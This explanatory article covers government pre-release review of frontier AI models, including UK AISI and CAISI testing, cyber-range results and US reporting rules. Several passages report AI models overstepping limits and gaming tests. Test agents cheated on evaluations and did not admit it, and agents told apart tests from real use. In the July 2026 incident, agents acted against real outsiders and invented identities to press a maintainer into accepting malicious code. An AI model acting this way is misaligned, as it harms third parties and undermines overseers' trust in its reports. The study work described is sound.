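# Government review of frontier AI models before release

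## What review before release means

In a government review of a frontier AI model before release, a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, examines the model before the developer makes it generally available. Several governments have tried this since 2023. They worry that general-purpose systems that write software and answer questions could also help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons. The arrangements vary widely in strictness. In some, a company files a document; in others, government scientists test the unreleased model; and in the strictest, nobody may release a model until an official agrees.

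An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, introduced the usual definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models available at the time. The definition leaves out powerful single-purpose systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. A model at the frontier in 2023 is nowhere near it now, so anyone who writes the term into a rule needs a further test to determine which models count on a given day.

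Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse certain requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate early in 2026. A reviewer therefore has to measure both what the model can do and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards.

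### The stages of release

A developer's own staff usually use a frontier model well before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

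While a model is used only internally, the developer can still retrain it, add safeguards, restrict it to a few employees or shelve it. Internal use is also risky, because staff may work with versions that lack the public safeguards, and a thief who copies the weights can do what they like with them. A review that starts shortly before launch comes late for these risks, and it never happens for a model that the company keeps to itself. Such models may become common. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants pointed to commercial pressure to release. Still, companies have a motive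 to hold these models back, since a model that speeds up research is worth more while competitors lack it.

Trusted partners get a model next, before the public, usually to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the best-known case. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make the model generally available. A review at this point can still change who gets access, which safeguards the developer must add, and whether a wider release follows.

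By a launch, most people mean general access through a service. Users send requests through an app, or through an interface that lets other software call the model, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, tighten a filter for every user at once, or withdraw the model. If reviewers find a problem after launch, the developer can therefore still act on it, but cannot undo what users have already done.

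Publishing the weights removes nearly all of this. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, and no one can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Safeguards are also easier to remove, because anyone with the weights can train the model further on harmful examples. One person can do this and share the altered model with everyone else, and the original developer has no way of knowing. The largest open-weight models, however, need so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

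A review can change an open-weight model only before the model is published. After that, the review's findings can only help others prepare. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need more cautious triggers for pre-release evaluation than models offered through a service. Their view carries some weight because several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. They do not treat openness as a mistake. Outside researchers can inspect an open model directly, and a hospital can run one without sending records to anyone else.

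*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes staged release, in which a small group uses the model first and the developer adjusts the safeguards before publishing the weights. This gives reviewers some evidence from real use while they can still act on it.

### Five kinds of government involvement

Press reports use the word "review" for arrangements that give governments very different powers. SecureWorld's headline, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, suggests that the reviews are mandatory, but the article describes voluntary evaluations.

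Reporting is the lightest form of review. The developer tells a government what it has built, what its own tests found and how it manages the risks. Officials don't have to examine the model themselves. They may ask questions later, but the developer doesn't need their approval to release the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act work roughly this way. Both require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report regularly on risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues observe that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan.

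In voluntary testing, government experts examine the model with the developer's permission. The developer can decline the testing or ignore the experts' advice. The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. SecureWorld reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the spring of 2026, some of them on versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see the underlying abilities. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

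A waiting period requires the developer to submit the model and wait a fixed time before release, but it does not let the government block the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined a proposed framework of this type, in which CAISI must evaluate a model but the developer may launch it if the deadline passes before the evaluation is finished. Such a rule would achieve little if the agency were understaffed, because the agency would receive every model but finish few of the tests.

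Under a licensing rule, an AI developer may not release a model until a public authority approves it, just as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it. If the authority does nothing, the model stays unreleased. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) sets up voluntary early access for the US government and expressly rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics reply that practice can differ from the text. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to a launch that OpenAI limited at the government's request, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. The order's disclaimer cannot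 settle whether that amounts to licensing, which depends on what a company could expect if it refused.

Recall happens after release. A developer or a government can withdraw a model that people already use, much as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. In June 2026 a US export-control order led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models, which De Mooy (2026) discusses in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Withdrawal was possible because Anthropic ran the models as a service. Published weights would be much harder to recall because other people would already have copies.

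### The case for looking first

The clearest argument for review before release comes from software security. Programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider steal data or take control of a machine. An attacker can use such a flaw the day they learn of it, while a defender has to confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. A model that finds flaws helps both sides, but the attacker has less left to do once a flaw is found.

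Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The figure of 75 makes the backlog look somewhat worse than it was. By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps it private for 90 days, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it. Even so, a public launch in April would have given attackers the same search tool while hundreds of the flaws it could find were still unpatched.

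Strictly, this is an argument for giving defenders a head start, which Anthropic arranged without a government rule. Government review can add the judgement of someone with no product to sell. Governments also hold classified threat intelligence that developers lack, as Bengio and colleagues note.

How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly defenders use it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives an exact condition: the chosen defenders must have their protection in place before the public release, and also before capable adversaries get a comparable model by some other route, such as theft or a foreign release. Suppose that defenders finish at a constant rate μ, that adversaries succeed at a constant rate λ, and that the public release comes after a time τ. The chance of a real head start is then

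μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If the window is thirty days and adversaries need a little over a year on average, as in Commey's baseline, defenders who need two weeks on average have about an 86 per cent chance of finishing within the window and before the adversaries. If defenders need ninety days, the chance drops to about 27 per cent. The baseline is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the adversaries' speed hardly affects the result in a window this short. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly defenders make repairs, and the two-week figure covers only writing a patch, not installing it.

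Commey also describes how withholding a model can backfire if well-funded adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, since the restriction then hinders defenders more than adversaries. Withholding may still be worthwhile, because it also keeps the model from opportunists who have no other way to get one.

The most common political objection concerns competition. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued a longer review period in the US order would slow product releases. The think tank Third Way warns that punitive oversight would drive innovation elsewhere and give China momentum.

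### Questions to ask of any scheme

Review schemes differ in who submits a model, what triggers the review, what the reviewers test, how long they have, and what happens after a bad result.

Which developers a review scheme covers depends partly on whether the law requires all of them to take part or lets them volunteer. It also depends on where developers are based and how they release their models. A rule that covers domestic companies with hosted services may leave out a foreign developer whose weights anyone can download.

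Lawmakers have mostly based the trigger for review on the amount of computation used in training. An earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. This measure is convenient because a developer knows the number before training starts. De Mooy calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk, because additional training that takes little computation can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. A test of dangerous abilities tracks risk more closely, but a developer may not learn until late whether its model qualifies, particularly if the threshold is secret. The trigger also determines whether review happens at first internal use, before partners get access, or just before launch.

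Reviewers may test only for hacking, or also for biological weapons and loss of human control over the system. They may see the model with or without its safeguards. In either case, a dangerous ability can escape notice because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Better tools and prompts can also raise a model's abilities after the test, as the UK government paper warned in 2023. If reviewers find no dangerous abilities, that result therefore applies only to the model as they saw it, with the tools they gave it.

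Developers need to know how long a review can last, what event starts the review period, who may extend it and what happens when it ends. De Mooy argues for a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

If a review produces a bad result, officials might let the launch go ahead, attach conditions, limit the model to certain users, delay the release for a set period while they gather evidence, or restrict the model under a named law. De Mooy wants them to choose from a closed list of this kind and give written reasons, with a right of appeal, because a developer cannot challenge a decision it does not understand.

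## Voluntary testing by the UK and US government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before launch. Developers take part voluntarily, so neither institute can impose any of these outcomes.

### From Bletchley Park to the May 2026 agreements

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), as it was then called, in November 2023, the same month it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the institute's posts, it had hired 23 researchers and begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and its technical team had grown to more than 30 by May. That month it published its first technical results, which covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the ability to act autonomously and the strength of safeguards. By October 2024 it had reported results for four large language models from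 major companies and run several tests on models before their launch.

The US Commerce Department set up a counterpart to the UK institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff. The US institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover the other frontier developers. President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its reporting duty for developers, on 20 January 2025, but the voluntary agreements continued.

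In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation at the time. He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said CAISI would evaluate commercial systems and enhance American innovation, while making sure they met national security standards.

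The institute was founded to work on safety, but its role was now to serve industry and national security and to monitor foreign competitors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The aims stated in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* include a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The testing itself seems to have changed less than the language around it. The same measurement of how well a model breaks into computers can reveal a danger and show how far ahead of China the United States is.

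The UK institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, but it kept a broader programme. In April 2026 it published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and on how a question's wording affects a model's tendency to flatter the user.

NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. The American scheme thus included five large developers. The agreements support testing in classified facilities, which matters when the test questions would themselves help an attacker. Also on 5 May, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous abilities and safeguards. It had expanded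 its research arrangement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

### How a test works

Developers have given the institutes very different amounts of access for testing. Anthropic's account of its cooperation in September 2025 describes about the most extensive access. According to the summary in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), government researchers received systems at several stages of development, in configurations that the public never saw, along with internal security information. They could work with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Later that year, UK AISI tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 saved before the public launch.

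Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Testing these versions shows what someone could do with the model after finding a jailbreak or stealing the weights. Testers evaluate the safeguards separately, by trying to get past the filters while they are switched on. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

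At the lowest level of access, testers may have little more than a hosted service. When the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

The American tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. UK AISI covers these areas too, and also tests how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm.

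Hacking tests are the best documented, and they come in two forms. UK AISI measures specific skills with narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text. The other form is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

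The model works on a range as an agent, meaning that it plans, runs commands, reads the output and tries again without a person guiding each step. Testers place it on a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and give it tools. They also cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it may process. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for an expert-level challenge and up to 100 million for an attempt at a range. Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers repeat each task and report an average.

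UK AISI found that models kept making progress on the ranges up to the cap of 100 million tokens, and it expected further progress beyond that. An attacker who spent more than the test budget could therefore get further with the same model.

Other errors inflate the score. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so testers have to read the record of the agent's actions as well as its score. An agent may also work out where it is running. In April 2026 the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform and took steps to hide its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

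The developer and some people in government receive the results. UK findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members come from agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Experts from across government may also take part in the tests. NIST describes any resulting changes to products as voluntary, so a developer may fix a fault, delay the launch, or release the model as it is.

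### What the published tests found

The institutes published two joint pre-deployment evaluations in 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The evaluations showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased commercial model and publish a report on it, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The models of that year were weak at hacking by later standards. In spring 2026, UK AISI wrote that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

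UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026. The model succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to take over the whole network in the range "The Last Ones". It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment. That failure is weak evidence of its skill with such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come earlier in the attack.

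A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to institute findings quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, because the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate after three successes runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

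In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot AI released it as a service but before the company was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the strongest US models. The testers had disabled the US models' system-level safeguards. The table shows the results on The Last Ones.

| Model | Results published | Attempts that took over the network | Average steps completed, of 32 | Source |
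|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | Shah |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | July 2026 | none | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

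The average number of steps is the more informative column because it includes failed attempts. By that measure, Kimi K3 was close to Opus 4.6 and well behind the US leaders.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public test built at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

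The institutes combine results from different tests on a single scale so that they can compare models. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's place on this scale is uncertain because its score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores were based on a wider set of tasks.

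These results do not directly show how much danger a well-run company faces. The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also deliberately built a route through the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own once given network access. It declined to say whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems, but has said it will build ranges with active defences to find out.

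These results also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate would nearly triple the length in a year, and the second would increase it nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though the institute couldn't yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

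### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the internet open so that agents could download tools. Staff found that agents in ten of the runs had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

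Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but these runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm in the real world, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this had depended on an alert human.

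The test setup was partly to blame. In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went outside the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Researchers at the institute later reran the situation in simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. These results make it hard to excuse bad conduct in a test by saying the model thought nothing was real.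 Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The incident exposed a trade-off in pre-release testing. Testers remove safeguards and allow internet access to find the upper limit of what a model can do, but those settings also make it possible for the test to hurt somebody. UK AISI now requires a positive justification for internet access on its ranges and is adding monitoring that can block an agent as it works. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. Both responses are sensible, but they probably make realistic testing slower to arrange.

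### Whether testing leads to repairs

The public evidence that the institutes find problems is much stronger than the evidence that developers fix them before launch. The most direct evidence of such fixes comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that government testers had tried to get around early versions of its protections and that their findings informed changes to its defences. This is plausible because the safeguards were still under development, when changes are easier to make. However, Anthropic was describing a partnership that it wanted to present well, and its account does not establish what its own staff would have found without help. The UK government likewise says that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems.

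The improvement is easier to measure for Mythos 5, although it came only in the next model. Anthropic ran simulations in which a model had the opportunity to take severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, in about 30 per cent. The improvement came a few weeks after the UK finding, but it is unclear whether the finding caused it. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. The UK finding also came late for a pre-release review, because selected organisations were already using Mythos 5 in June.

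Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, so the institute could not check the improvement beforehand. The company gave comparable US organisations access, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and has not publicly explained the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that UK officials feared only the US government would review frontier AI. OpenAI did submit GPT-6 Astra to the institute before releasing it that month. UK AISI later found that in simulations the model attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

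### Time, staff, secrecy and power

Neither NIST's announcement of the agreements nor UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview states how many days the testers had. Executive Order 14409 later mentioned a 30-day window, but for a separate framework. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and the institutes published their assessment on 23 July, so they had at most a week with the public version. In that time they ran one benchmark and ten attempts at one range, and they called the result preliminary. A week is apparently enough for a rough measure of hacking skill, but probably not for a thorough search for jailbreaks, which has no natural end, or for biology tests that need human participants.

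Staff numbers also limit the work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the US has the smaller institute even though most of the tested models originate there. CAISI has also just taken on testing for three more AI developers.

Outsiders can check only a little of the American work. NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". The phrase follows a mention of evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total may include models that were already on sale. Some of the models remained unreleased, so at least part of the testing took place before release, but NIST does not say how much. The number of models tested may also be smaller than the number of evaluations, since testers can examine one model several times during its development.

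Since the renaming, CAISI has published several reports on Chinese models that were already available. It examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025, then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but behind the leading US models. These reports help a business decide whether to use a Chinese model, but they do not cover what CAISI found in American models before launch or whether the developers acted on it.

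In June 2026 even this limited publication came into doubt. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the testing unit as national security concerns grew. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asked the administration to let the centre publish as far as possible. He argued on competitive grounds that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned companies about security flaws in Chinese models. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four weeks later, so any ban was either partial or short-lived. That assessment also concerned a Chinese model, and its written findings give a group average for the leading US models without naming them.

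Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how testers broke a safeguard would show others how to break it, and developers would share less if they expected the institutes to publish such accounts. But a report can leave out the method and still state which version the institute tested, for how long, how serious the problems were, and whether the developer fixed them before launch. UK AISI's report on its own failed exercise disclosed considerably more than that.

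Voluntary access can also end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the testing. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). It had reportedly reversed the request by October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). UK AISI never had a legal right to the models.

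Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. The criticism is fair in that neither institute can delay a launch. But he undervalues the access the institutes have gained through goodwill, including to models without safeguards and internal security data, which a company might contest in detail if a statute required it. When the US government cut off access to a frontier model in June 2026, it used export controls, a power that CAISI does not have.

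## Two early rules that were withdrawn

In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report on their largest AI models. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told internet platforms to get permission before offering AI models it considered under-tested. Biden's successor revoked the American order after almost fifteen months, and the Indian ministry dropped its permission requirement after two weeks. Opponents in both countries argued that the rules would hold back innovation, but both rules had other weaknesses, so it isn't obvious why each was withdrawn.

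### A duty to report

An American president can impose duties on companies by executive order only under a power that the Constitution or a statute already provides. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president steer private industry for national defence. It also lets the president demand information from companies, for instance to study whether American industry can support that defence.

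The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from every company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model counted even if safeguards kept users from using those abilities.

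Until Commerce set its own conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights, and how the weights were secured. It also had to hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to include whatever it had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The interim wording covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had not tested for a danger had nothing to report about it.

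The order required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At that speed, a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic. The government would therefore know roughly who was able to train a reportable model, as well as who said they were doing so.

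These provisions only required companies to inform the government, and none of them let an official stop a training run or delay a launch. The order did ask the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that might help people make weapons, so its drafters were thinking about stronger controls.

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results".

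### Commerce's proposal of September 2024

The survey was a one-off. On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published a proposal for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects covered in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. Once a company had given notice, it would have to report every quarter until it had filed seven consecutive reports of no such activity.

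Under this system, officials could have learned of a model before its training began, much earlier than under the voluntary testing agreements. They would also have heard about models that a company kept for internal use. But the proposal did not connect the timetable to release, so a company could have launched a model before answering the bureau's questions about it.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy, and that answering its questions would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. Agencies have a motive to estimate low, and questions about security would take up the time of expensive staff. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work.

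A leak might have harmed the companies more than the paperwork would have. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but this ban does not prevent hackers from stealing it.

### The legal objection

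Because the Act concerns industrial supply, the bureau had to justify safety reports as a way to support the defence industry. It argued that makers of military equipment would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It added that the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of models. This was an odd purpose for a rule that opponents accused of holding back American AI, and it probably resulted largely from the choice of statute.

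*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that the Act did not authorise the president to require these reports. Mehra granted that the Act's wording on information is broad, but the president may collect information only to carry out the Act, and earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages, from wartime minerals to vaccines. On this view, a court would look for a clear connection between the reports and a specific defence need, and would instead find vague worries about ethics and bias.

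The argument is weaker against the reporting duty than against the order as a whole. The stated purposes of the section that created the duty were national defence and critical infrastructure, and its questions covered biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. Mehra's examples of remote purposes, such as discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content, came from the order's wider aims. Mehra also thought courts might accept an order from President Trump requiring companies to disclose security weaknesses, if he presented it as protection against foreign adversaries. That comes close to conceding that a narrower order could have required much the same reports. The repeal came before any court could settle the matter.

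### Repeal in January 2025

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised in a single sentence to cancel Biden's order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). Republicans combined the two complaints in their July 2024 platform, writing that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

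Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order put complex burdens on small businesses and risked giving up America's edge to China. His complaint about small businesses cannot have been about the reporting duty, which applied to at most 15 large companies by the bureau's count. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the compute threshold, which he saw as an attempt to regulate mathematics and research, and said his firm would oppose candidates who wanted such regulation. Adam Thierer argued on constitutional grounds, in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, that the White House should not make AI law "by executive decree".

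Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden administration actions that he cancelled together (Federal Register, 2025). In the introduction to the list, he attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI.

Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the reasons three days later. It described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and told officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), added that the requirements were "unnecessarily burdensome" and threatened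 American leadership. Neither document names a model or product that the reporting duty had delayed.

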